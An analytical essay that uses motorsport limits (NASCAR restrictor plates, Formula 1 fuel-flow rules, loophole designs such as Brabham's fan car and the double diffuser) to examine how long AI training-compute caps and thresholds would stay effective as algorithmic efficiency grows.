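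The formula fits real cars reasonably well. In 2017 the World Rally Championship enlarged its restrictors from 33 to 36 millimetres, which allows 19% more air. The commonly quoted power rose from about 300 to about 380 horsepower. By the same arithmetic, efficiency rose from 33% to 35%.

A restrictor limits power only if the engine's air goes through it, which it did not on Toyota's rally cars in 1995. The fuel also matters, because some fuels, such as nitromethane, carry their own oxygen and so need less air. An air limit therefore needs a fuel rule as well.

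### NASCAR's restrictor plates

The longest test of an air limit comes from NASCAR, the main governing body of American stock-car racing. On 30 April 1987, Bill Elliott qualified at Talladega, a steeply banked oval in Alabama, at an average of 212.809 miles an hour. In the race three days later, Bobby Allison's car went airborne backwards and tore down part of the fence in front of the grandstand, injuring several spectators. From 1988, NASCAR required a restrictor plate at its two fastest tracks, Talladega and Daytona. The plate was a flat piece of metal beneath the carburettor, with four holes that were at first an inch across.

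The plates cut the engines' power by roughly a third, but pole speed at Talladega the next spring was only 6.5% lower, at 199 miles an hour. Speed fell less than power because, at high speed, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed. Even if the cars had otherwise stayed the same, a 6.5% reduction in speed would have required about 18% less power. Teams were also improving their bodywork, so NASCAR had to remove more than 18%.

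NASCAR kept adjusting the plate afterwards. At times it reduced the holes to seven eighths of an inch, which cut their area by 23%. In February 2011, when pairs of cars running nose to tail passed 206 miles an hour at Daytona, it took another sixty-fourth of an inch off the diameter within days. In 2019 it replaced the plate with a tapered spacer, a thicker block whose holes narrow gradually. A smooth taper lets through more air than a sharp-edged hole of the same diameter.

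Elliott's record still stands almost forty years later, though the cars kept improving. In 2004 Rusty Wallace tested a car without a plate at Talladega and averaged 216 miles an hour, when the fastest qualifiers with plates were doing about 190. The limit on one input held down speed for decades. Drivers on those ovals keep the throttle fully open for most of the lap, so a car has little chance to make up in the corners what it loses on the straights. NASCAR could also change the size of the holes in the plates whenever speeds crept up.

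The plates were better at limiting speed than at improving safety. When every car has nearly the same limited power, nobody can pull away, and a car gains more from the lower drag behind another car than its own engine can provide. The cars therefore run inches apart in packs of twenty or more, and one mistake can wreck a large part of the field. This happens often enough that fans and drivers call it "the Big One". Spectators were injured again in 2009, when Carl Edwards's car flew into the Talladega fence on the last lap despite the plate.

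### From fuel mass to fuel energy

In 2014, Formula 1 limited the source of engine power even more directly by capping fuel flow at 100 kilograms an hour. Petrol holds about 43 megajoules per kilogram, so this flow supplies about 1.2 megawatts. An engine that is 30% efficient turns that into 360 kilowatts, and one that is 50% efficient produces 600 kilowatts.

The FIA's *2014 Formula One Technical Regulations* (2011), an early version of the rules, needed no boost limit. Renault expected boost pressure to peak at around 3.5 bar without one, since extra air is of little use without extra fuel. Below 10,500 revolutions a minute, the rules reduced the permitted fuel flow in proportion to engine speed. Otherwise an engine could have burned its full allowance at low revs, where it loses less to friction. Above that speed the allowance was constant, so revving higher increased friction without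 providing more fuel.

Speedcafe's *2013 Formula One engine rules finalised* (2010) reported that the FIA wanted to cut fuel consumption by 35% but keep performance at its 2010 level, using energy recovery to make up the shortfall. The limit was still severe, cutting maximum fuel flow by about 41% from the 170 kilograms an hour that Renault's unblown 2013 engine typically burned.

Reeves and Samuel (2022), in *Numerical simulation of ethanol based fuels in an F1 power unit*, put the efficiency of the old engines at 29%, which gives about 590 kilowatts from 170 kilograms of fuel an hour. Renault expected roughly 450 kilowatts from its first engine under the limit, an efficiency of about 38%. By 2019, according to Reeves and Samuel, efficiency had passed 50%, which corresponds to 600 kilowatts. In about five years, engineers had made up for losing two fifths of the fuel. The rules helped by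 allowing a generator on the turbocharger shaft, which turned waste heat in the exhaust into electricity.

When rules limit fuel, teams can gain power by burning other things, including the engine's lubricating oil. *FIA clarify stance on Mercedes-AMG's F1 oil burn limits* (O'Brien, 2017) reported that the FIA limited oil consumption to 0.9 litres per 100 kilometres in 2017. At an average of 220 kilometres an hour, that is about 1.7 kilograms of oil an hour, which could add less than 2% to the fuel supply. Enforcing a limit on fuel flow also depends on the sensor that measures it, and in 2019 the FIA suspected that Ferrari was exceeding the limit without the sensor showing it.

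The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Power Unit* explains that the rules for 2026 limit fuel flow by energy instead of mass or volume. The fuel must now come from sustainable sources, such as plant waste or captured carbon, and its energy per kilogram can vary with how it is made. A limit in kilograms would have favoured the supplier whose fuel had the most energy per kilogram, much as the earlier limit in litres favoured cold petrol and toluene.

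Professional Motorsport World gives the new limit as 3,000 megajoules an hour, or 833 kilowatts. The table shows the crankshaft power each limit allows at different efficiencies.

| Efficiency | 34 mm restrictor (720 kW of fuel energy) | 100 kg/h of petrol (1,190 kW) | 3,000 MJ/h (833 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 220 kW | 360 kW | 250 kW |
| 40% | 290 kW | 480 kW | 330 kW |
| 50% | 360 kW | 600 kW | 420 kW |

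When the rules fix the fuel energy an engine receives, its power can rise only through greater efficiency, which cannot exceed 100%. An engine that is already 50% efficient cannot double its power within the limit, and heat losses will keep it well short of that. A rule-maker can therefore estimate in advance how much power engineers might recover. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling on how much capability an AI developer can get from each computing operation. The 2026 rules also restrict efficiency indirectly by lowering the maximum compression ratio, though manufacturers were soon arguing about how to measure it.

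The FIA is aiming for about 400 kilowatts from the 2026 engine, down from the roughly 630 that Professional Motorsport World gives for its predecessor. But it has raised the limit on the electric motor from 120 kilowatts to 350, so their combined maximum is still about 750.

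## How long a fixed limit on training compute lasts

Formula 1's engineers took about five years to win back the power they lost to the 2014 fuel limit. To make a similar estimate for AI, researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (E·C in the production function above). If new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP matches what previously took 3 × 10^24. Efficiency here includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

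Suppose a rule caps training runs at C and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years the largest legal run is worth C × g^t in the operations of the year the cap began. The time it takes to match some larger amount D is

t = log(D/C) / log g

If training efficiency grows threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP will allow capabilities that once took 10^26 FLOP after about 4.2 years. With tenfold growth, this takes two years. Cutting the cap to a tenth delays that point by only 2.1 years at threefold growth and one year at tenfold.

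### How fast efficiency grows

In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Ho discusses the weaknesses of that work in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026. With newer data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The method also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at the same time, and correcting for this might make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

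A later method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. Then they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Measuring k requires models of different sizes that developers trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three families separately gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs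 from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

On the same figures, the capability of leading models was rising by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, Ho and colleagues would expect it to rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimates imply that a cap that did not affect efficiency growth would slow progress by a little under half.

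Other approaches give lower estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models, removes the part due to cheaper hardware, and finds gains of about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has the advantage of including gains made after pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the gains from experiments and finds 2.1-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) holds data and model size fixed and finds only 1.6-fold.

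The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also advocate a cap, estimated this from the models that had used the least compute so far to reach each capability level. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median of 16× per year and a weighted average of 60×, and he expects about 20× for the following year. Some of this progress probably comes from distillation, which can bring a small model close to the best existing one but not past it.

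| Estimate | Basis | Growth per year | Years for 10^24 FLOP to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| The 2024 estimate | Historical models, pre-training only | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 4.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3 | 4.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 3.7 |
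| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests on one scale | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | Judgement, all training included | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 |
| MIRI | Judgement, catch-up progress | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so averaging them would mean little. The lower ones mostly leave out post-training or better data, where developers have lately put much of their effort. The higher ones rely on public tests, which developers can tune a model to do well on. Threefold to tenfold a year seems a reasonable working range. At those rates, the 10^24 cap would permit the equivalent of 10^26 after two to four years.

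### Whether progress would continue under a cap

All of these figures come from years when developers kept training larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on that growth. They trained small language models with and without algorithmic improvements from the past decade. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

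The switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer stood out from the other changes. Nearly all language models now use the Transformer, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolation puts the advantage at about 77-fold at the scale typical of 2017 and more than 350-fold at the scale typical of 2023. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that matter more in large runs, the Transformer and a later correction to how developers balance model size against data.

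So the same invention became several times more valuable because developers used it in bigger runs. A cap would end such gains. Developers at the cap would need new inventions, and they might overlook some good ones that look unimpressive at the sizes they could test.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data. Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A cap on training compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

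Researchers might still find many new methods under a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each. About half would have been possible under a cap set at the computation used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

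Those hypothetical limits apply to all the computation behind an innovation. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would be about 500 times higher than the GPT-2 limit and would not restrict the number of runs. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A 10^24 FLOP cap would not have stopped them from discovering it, but it would have limited how much anyone could gain from it.

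Barnett's count probably understates how much compute research needs. It covers the experiments in the original publications, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method works in large models. It also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer, and the University of Chicago team mentioned earlier found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute. The compute needed is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation that requires real experiments will take about 10^24 FLOP. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully.

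How long the limit lasts depends heavily on whether progress slows. The next table gives the years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run under three assumptions. "Halves" means growth halves on a logarithmic scale, so threefold growth a year becomes 1.7-fold.

| Growth before the cap | No slowdown | Halves at once | Halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 | 12.4 | Never (levels off at 9-fold) |
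| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | Never (levels off at 24-fold) |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

In the last column the gains keep shrinking, so their total approaches a limit of about g^2.9. If efficiency was tripling each year before the cap, developers would never reach the equivalent of 10^26. If it was growing tenfold a year, the slowdown would delay them by only 17 months. Under a cap on single runs, developers would still have their researchers and the rest of their chips, so a gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden halving.

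### When AI speeds up the research

Progress might also accelerate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in late 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

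Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds with the method of Ho and colleagues. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

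If the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency rises by some factor, the life of a cap is divided by that factor. The 4.2 years at threefold growth become 3.0 with a speed-up of 1.4, and 2.2 with a speed-up of 1.9. Even these estimates may be too long, because overall progress comes partly from larger training runs. If those did not contribute to the acceleration, efficiency must have sped up by more than overall progress did.

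Developers could keep using their existing models under a cap on new training, so they would not lose this help. The cap would stop them from training much larger assistants, which might eventually limit the acceleration. But forecasts based on the years before 2025 now look more likely to overstate than understate how long a cap would last.

### The proposed hard caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early fixed limit, a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals for international agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, specify a figure for the limit. They are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues; *Toward a Global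 Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Create a "pause button" for AI, including chips that stop at a set number of operations |
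| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prevent the development of superintelligence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Keep out both human-level general AI and superintelligence |

The two stricter caps would have prohibited GPT-4, while the other two would have allowed a training run fifty times as large as GPT-4's. By the formula above, choosing 10^24 over 10^27 adds 6.3 years if growth is threefold a year and three years if it is tenfold.

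Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Their cap is only slightly below the compute used for some strong recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, developers will be able to train more capable models at the cap, perhaps much more capable.

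The coalition could keep lowering the cap, as a racing authority might keep cutting the fuel allowance. To hold effective compute constant, it would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year if algorithmic efficiency triples annually, and by 90% if efficiency grows tenfold. At the slower rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 4 × 10^21 after five years, about twice the compute used to train GPT-2.

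Smaller runs need fewer chips, and small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could detect most facilities with 10,000 H100s that aren't deliberately hidden, because the cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. At their rated speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in under four months.

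### Limits on research as well as compute

For this reason Scher and colleagues pair their cap with a ban on algorithms research that advances towards superintelligence, and on research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise a dangerous model might eventually require only a single consumer graphics card, which no government could monitor.

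The argument holds if efficiency keeps growing at anything like its recent rate. The draft agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary, and a cap alone would not last nearly that long unless progress slowed sharply.

But research is harder to regulate than compute, because officials can count chips and operations but have to judge whether an idea advances towards superintelligence. A method for training a medical model with less compute may also work for a dangerous one. A broad ban would stop a lot of harmless work, while a narrow one would invite disputes about what it covers.

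Barnett, who supports such limits, acknowledges that verifying them would be hard. Researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate. A government with nothing to hide might still refuse to open its classified programmes to inspectors, so its rivals could not tell whether it was complying. However, few people can currently advance the leading models, so others might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret project. Recruitment would become a weaker sign if AI systems could do the research themselves, and METR's findings suggest that they already do a significant part of it.

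Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of their agreement as a whole. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current course creates more. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so someone who considers that unlikely would have little reason to accept them.

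### Thresholds as first filters

A threshold like the EU's remains useful if it keeps identifying the models that deserve scrutiny. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds do this badly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger predecessors. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat the previous year's Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. If regulators use compute at all, she would prefer a threshold that is adjusted as models change and combined with other measures of risk.

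Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the limit, but they regard compute as the best first filter available. Neither side defends a permanent figure, and they disagree mainly about how much regulators should rely on compute.

If training efficiency has tripled every year since 2023, a run just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, or 13 times the compute used for GPT-4, yet it falls outside the presumption of systemic risk. The most capable models still tend to use the most compute, well above the threshold, so the rule covers them but not the smaller models that match them a year or two later.

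Whether that is good enough depends on the danger. Heim and Koessler's filter works if the main worry is new capabilities that nobody has studied, because those will probably appear first in the largest models. Hooker's objection is much stronger if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because a smaller training run is enough to produce it each year.

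These two aims also require opposite changes to the threshold. Regulators would have to lower it as efficiency improves to keep covering a fixed level of capability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep singling out the leaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so, which leaves open whether it should go up or down.

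## Performance gained outside the wording of a rule

A fixed threshold gradually goes out of date, even when everybody complies in good faith. A limit can also fail within a single season if a competitor finds a way to gain performance that the wording does not cover.

In racing this has happened in two ways. Engineers have invented devices that the drafters never imagined, and competitors have entered favourable categories that the drafters created to help a different kind of competitor.

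### Devices the drafters did not imagine

In 1978 the Formula 1 rules banned movable devices that affected a car's aerodynamics. According to Straw's *Nine things you may not know about Brabham's iconic F1 fan car*, that year's rules included a new exception for devices whose primary purpose was not aerodynamic. Gordon Murray, who designed Brabham's cars, needed the exception because he could not copy the rival Lotus, which had a shaped underside that lowered the air pressure beneath the car and so pressed its tyres onto the track. Brabham's Alfa Romeo engine was too wide to leave room for that shape.

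Murray sealed off the engine bay, laid the radiator flat on top of the engine and put a large fan at the back of the car. The fan drew air through the radiator to cool the engine. It also drew air from under the car, and flexible skirts along the sides kept more air from getting in. In Motor Sport's *Vacuum clean-up*, he said the words "primary function" had been the breakthrough. His lawyers advised him that the phrase meant more than 50%, so the fan was legal if more than half its work was cooling.

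Officials visited the factory to check. *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan*, a Motor Sport report from that summer, says Murray put the split at 70% cooling and 30% downforce (the aerodynamic force that presses a car onto the track), and that the officials calculated roughly the same. Straw says over 55% of the fan's power went to cooling, and the fan passed on either measurement.

Nobody outside the team knows how much faster the fan made the car, because Brabham hid the gain. According to Straw, the drivers qualified for the Swedish Grand Prix with full fuel tanks and tried to avoid pole position. Niki Lauda then won the race with what he later called "embarrassing ease", although the fan took about 30 horsepower from the engine.

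The race was on 17 June. Motor Sport reported that the governing body banned fans on safety grounds on 23 June, after its chairman used his casting vote against a compromise that would have let the car race until August. Murray disputed this years later, telling Motor Sport that the car "was never banned" and that he still had the officials' letter. According to Straw, the wording changed only for 1979, and Brabham's owner, Bernie Ecclestone, withdrew the car because he needed the support of the other team owners. Whichever account is right, the car never raced again. Lotus had already mocked up its own fan car before the officials met, so the whole field would probably have adopted fans if they had stayed in use.

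The next case lasted much longer. For 2009, the FIA rewrote the bodywork rules to make overtaking easier, after a working group had aimed to cut downforce by up to half from its 2006 level. One target was the diffuser, the rising section at the back of the floor that lowers the pressure under the car. The new rule required any bodywork in that area "visible from beneath the car" to be within 175 millimetres of the lowest surface of the floor.

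Brawn, Toyota and Williams each built a second diffuser above the first, where it was hidden from below. Air had to reach it through the floor, which had two levels joined by vertical walls. The rules required those walls to be continuous and impervious, so teams could not cut holes in them. The three teams instead built several separate walls and let air through the spaces between them.

Their rivals protested, lost and appealed. In the judgment, which F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal* (2009) reproduces, the court accepted that this reading of the rules oddly bans one wall with a hole in it but allows two walls with a space between them. It said this followed necessarily from the text as written. It also noted that nobody had produced conclusive evidence that the design made overtaking harder.

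Sportstar reports an expert estimate that the device gave Brawn 5% more downforce and made its car up to half a second a lap faster. Brawn's Jenson Button won that year's championship, and the seven teams without the device all copied it. In F1Technical's *We will accept the decision* (2009), BMW's motorsport director complained that the ruling defeated the aim of reducing cornering speeds and would force those seven teams to spend heavily.

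In 2010, the teams agreed to require a continuous surface on the inner part of the diffuser from 2011, according to Autosport's *Double diffusers banned from 2011* (2010). Motorsport Week's *Diffuser ban will cost teams two-seconds a lap* (2010) reports that the teams expected to lose two seconds a lap, based on their own simulations. This was four times the estimate for Brawn's first version. Some of the difference may come from imprecise estimates, but teams had also had a year to redesign the rest of the car around the larger diffuser.

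McLaren's F-duct, also from 2010, was another way around the rule on movable parts. A rear wing presses the car down in corners, but on the straights it mostly adds drag. McLaren ran a duct from an inlet at the front of the car, past the driver, to the rear wing. When the driver covered a hole in the cockpit with an elbow, the air took a different path and blew across the wing, which stalled and lost much of its drag. The ban on moving bodywork didn't apply because, as Autosport explains, only the driver moved.

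Rivals struggled to copy the F-duct because the FIA had already homologated their chassis for the year. At the Spanish Grand Prix that May, the teams voted to ban it from 2011. Autosport's *Teams agree to ban F-ducts for 2011* (2010) gives cost and safety as their reasons. The new rule prohibited "any car system, device or procedure" that used the driver's movement to alter the aerodynamics, without mentioning ducts. Formula 1 then gave every car an official way to cut drag, a flap in the rear wing that drivers could open only where the rules allowed.

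Mercedes arrived at pre-season testing in February 2020 with a steering wheel that the driver could also push and pull. Pulling it changed the angle between the front wheels, which helped the driver manage tyre temperature and wear. Red Bull protested at the first race, citing the rule on aerodynamic influence and another that forbade adjusting the suspension of a moving car. *Mercedes DAS system ruled legal as Red Bull protest rejected (2020)* reports that the stewards dismissed the protest because they regarded the device as part of the steering, which a driver may adjust while moving. The rules for 2021 already prohibited such a device by requiring the alignment of the front wheels to depend only on how far the driver turned the steering wheel.

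### A concession that a rich team could use

The Indianapolis 500 case did not involve a new kind of device. In the early 1990s, the United States Auto Club (USAC) ran the race under slightly different rules from the rest of the American single-seater season. Most competitors used racing engines with camshafts above the cylinders, but USAC also wanted smaller teams to be able to race engines based on those in American road cars. These engines opened their valves through long pushrods, which add weight to the moving parts and limit how fast an engine can turn. To compensate, USAC allowed them looser limits.

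Motor Sport's *Building the 1,000bhp+ Penske PC23* reports that a pushrod engine could have a displacement of 209.3 cubic inches, against 161.7 for an ordinary racing engine, and a boost pressure of 55 inches of mercury, against 45. Multiplying the two ratios shows that it could draw in 58% more air per revolution. The concession existed because road-car engines were slow and heavy, but from 1991 USAC extended it to pushrod engines with no production parts, so teams no longer had to use a road-car engine to qualify for it.

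Roger Penske's team took up the offer in 1993. Its engine partner, Ilmor, secretly designed a pushrod engine purely for racing in about ten months. The engine, which carried the Mercedes name, made around 1,000 horsepower, perhaps 150 to 200 more than its rivals. According to the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, two Penske drivers led all but seven of the 200 laps in the 1994 race.

Fifteen days after the race, USAC cut the boost limit for purpose-built pushrod engines to 52 inches and left the limit for production-based ones at 55 (Greuter, 2009, *Mercedosaurus Rex at Indianapolic Park*). Ilmor tested its engine at the lower pressure, found it still more than competitive, and prepared to build 30 more. On 10 August, USAC cut the limit again, to 48 inches, and announced that it would ban the engines from 1996. At 48 inches the engine could still draw in 38% more air per turn than rival engines,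 but those turned faster. Ilmor found no advantage worth having and sent the new castings back to the foundry.

Penske called the second cut political, and he had some reason to be angry, since he said USAC had described the first as final. But USAC had meant the concession to help small teams, and it was about to make racing more expensive for everyone. Greuter reports that other teams expected to need a pushrod engine for Indianapolis and a conventional one for every other race, probably with a different chassis for each.

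Penske's partners expected the fast response and went ahead anyway, building the engine to win once. An engineer who worked on it recalls in Mercedes-AMG F1's *When Mercedes-Benz Tackled the Indianapolis 500* (2019) that everyone knew the authority would change the rules once the engine became public. The threat of closing a gap in the rules therefore deters a competitor only if the competitor cannot win before the gap is closed.

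| Case | What the wording left open | Gain | First race to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brabham fan, 1978 | Movable devices with another primary function | Unmeasured; won its only race | 6 days |
| Penske-Mercedes engine, 1994 | Extra displacement and boost for any pushrod engine | 150 to 200 horsepower | 15 days to the first cut, 73 to the second |
| Double diffuser, 2009 | Bodywork invisible from below | Half a second a lap at first, perhaps two seconds later | Two seasons |
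| McLaren F-duct, 2010 | Moving drivers, as opposed to moving bodywork | Higher speed on the straights | One season |
| Mercedes steering, 2020 | Wheel alignment changed through the steering | Better control of the tyres | One season |

An authority can respond more easily when competitors enter a favourable category than when they invent something. USAC could have worked out in advance how much air its concession allowed, and when the engine appeared it only had to change a number. The diffuser required new wording that the teams had to agree on, and by then most of them had paid for diffusers of their own. Brabham's fan combined the two. It was new to Formula 1, but Murray got it in through an exception written for devices such as cooling fans.

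### Catch-all clauses

One defence against inventions is to write a rule broad enough to cover things nobody has thought of yet. The best-known example in Formula 1 is the ban on movable aerodynamic devices, which has worked erratically. Officials cleared a fan that sucked the car onto the track. In 2006, the FIA used the ban against Renault's mass damper, a weight on a spring inside the nose of the car. The ban's later wording did not cover a duct that a driver worked with an elbow.

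The damper had no contact with outside air, but it steadied the car over bumps, which helped the tyres grip and kept the bodywork at a more consistent height above the track. The FIA argued that the damper therefore affected the aerodynamics and, because it also moved, fell under the ban. That August, the appeal court agreed, after Renault had been racing with the device for months.

A broad clause makes the legality of new designs hard to predict. A team can measure 175 millimetres, but it cannot be sure whether an official will later regard an enclosed weight as an aerodynamic device. The usual remedy is to ask officials first. In the damper case, the court wanted teams to seek official clarification of such innovations. But in the diffuser case it held that the rule, which provided that clarification "may be sought", created no duty to seek it. It added that the answers of the FIA's technical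 department were only advisory.

Even a team that asks the FIA whether a design is legal may learn little. Renault and Red Bull told the court that the FIA had earlier rejected designs like the double diffuser when they asked about them. The FIA replied that the two teams had asked about something different. A team that does not want to reveal its idea will ask a narrow question, and the answer may not apply to a rival's version.

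The 2009 rules also contained a broader safeguard, an opening statement that one purpose of the bodywork rules was to reduce the harm a car's wake does to the car behind. In the double diffuser case, the court said it could use this statement to interpret ambiguous wording but not to override clear wording, and that the statement was too general to enforce by itself. The case shows that LawAI's remedy of stating a rule's purpose may achieve little on its own.

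The FIA had not expected the statement to do more. Minutes from 2008, which it submitted to the court, describe the statement as a safeguard that would let the rules change if teams were regaining their old levels of downforce. A stated purpose may therefore be more useful for justifying the next rule than for punishing a breach of the current one. But everybody keeps the gain until the next rule takes effect.

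### How a model gains capability below a training threshold

The EU's compute threshold allows the same sort of gain. A developer can pre-train a model with well under 10^25 operations and then make it more capable in at least four ways. An example of each can be quantified.

One option for the developer is to add a different kind of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek made an early version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, using problems such as mathematics questions. The score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later put the post-training for R1 and R1-Zero together at about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the roughly 2.8 million used for the base model. R1's total of about 4 × 10^24 operations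 was still less than half the EU threshold.

Using more compute at inference can improve a model's performance without further training. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each contest question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This kind of voting works best where answers are short and easy to compare. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons longer. Ansari offers no measurement to support the hundredfold reduction.

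The trade also has a running cost, because the developer pays for training once but for inference with every question. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an extra 50,000 tokens on a question takes a model with 100 billion parameters about 10^16 operations. Cutting training from 10^26 to 10^24 operations would save enough for about ten billion such questions. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would use up the saving in ten days, while a small group with a few thousand questions about a weapon would use almost none of it. So commercial pressure will keep the most popular models well trained, but it gives little protection against the rarer uses that regulators worry about most.

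Distillation lets a developer benefit from somebody else's training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from its large model, to fine-tune a much smaller Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The small model scored 72.6% on the same contest. It reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, because the large model's ways of reasoning were easier to learn from examples than to develop from scratch.

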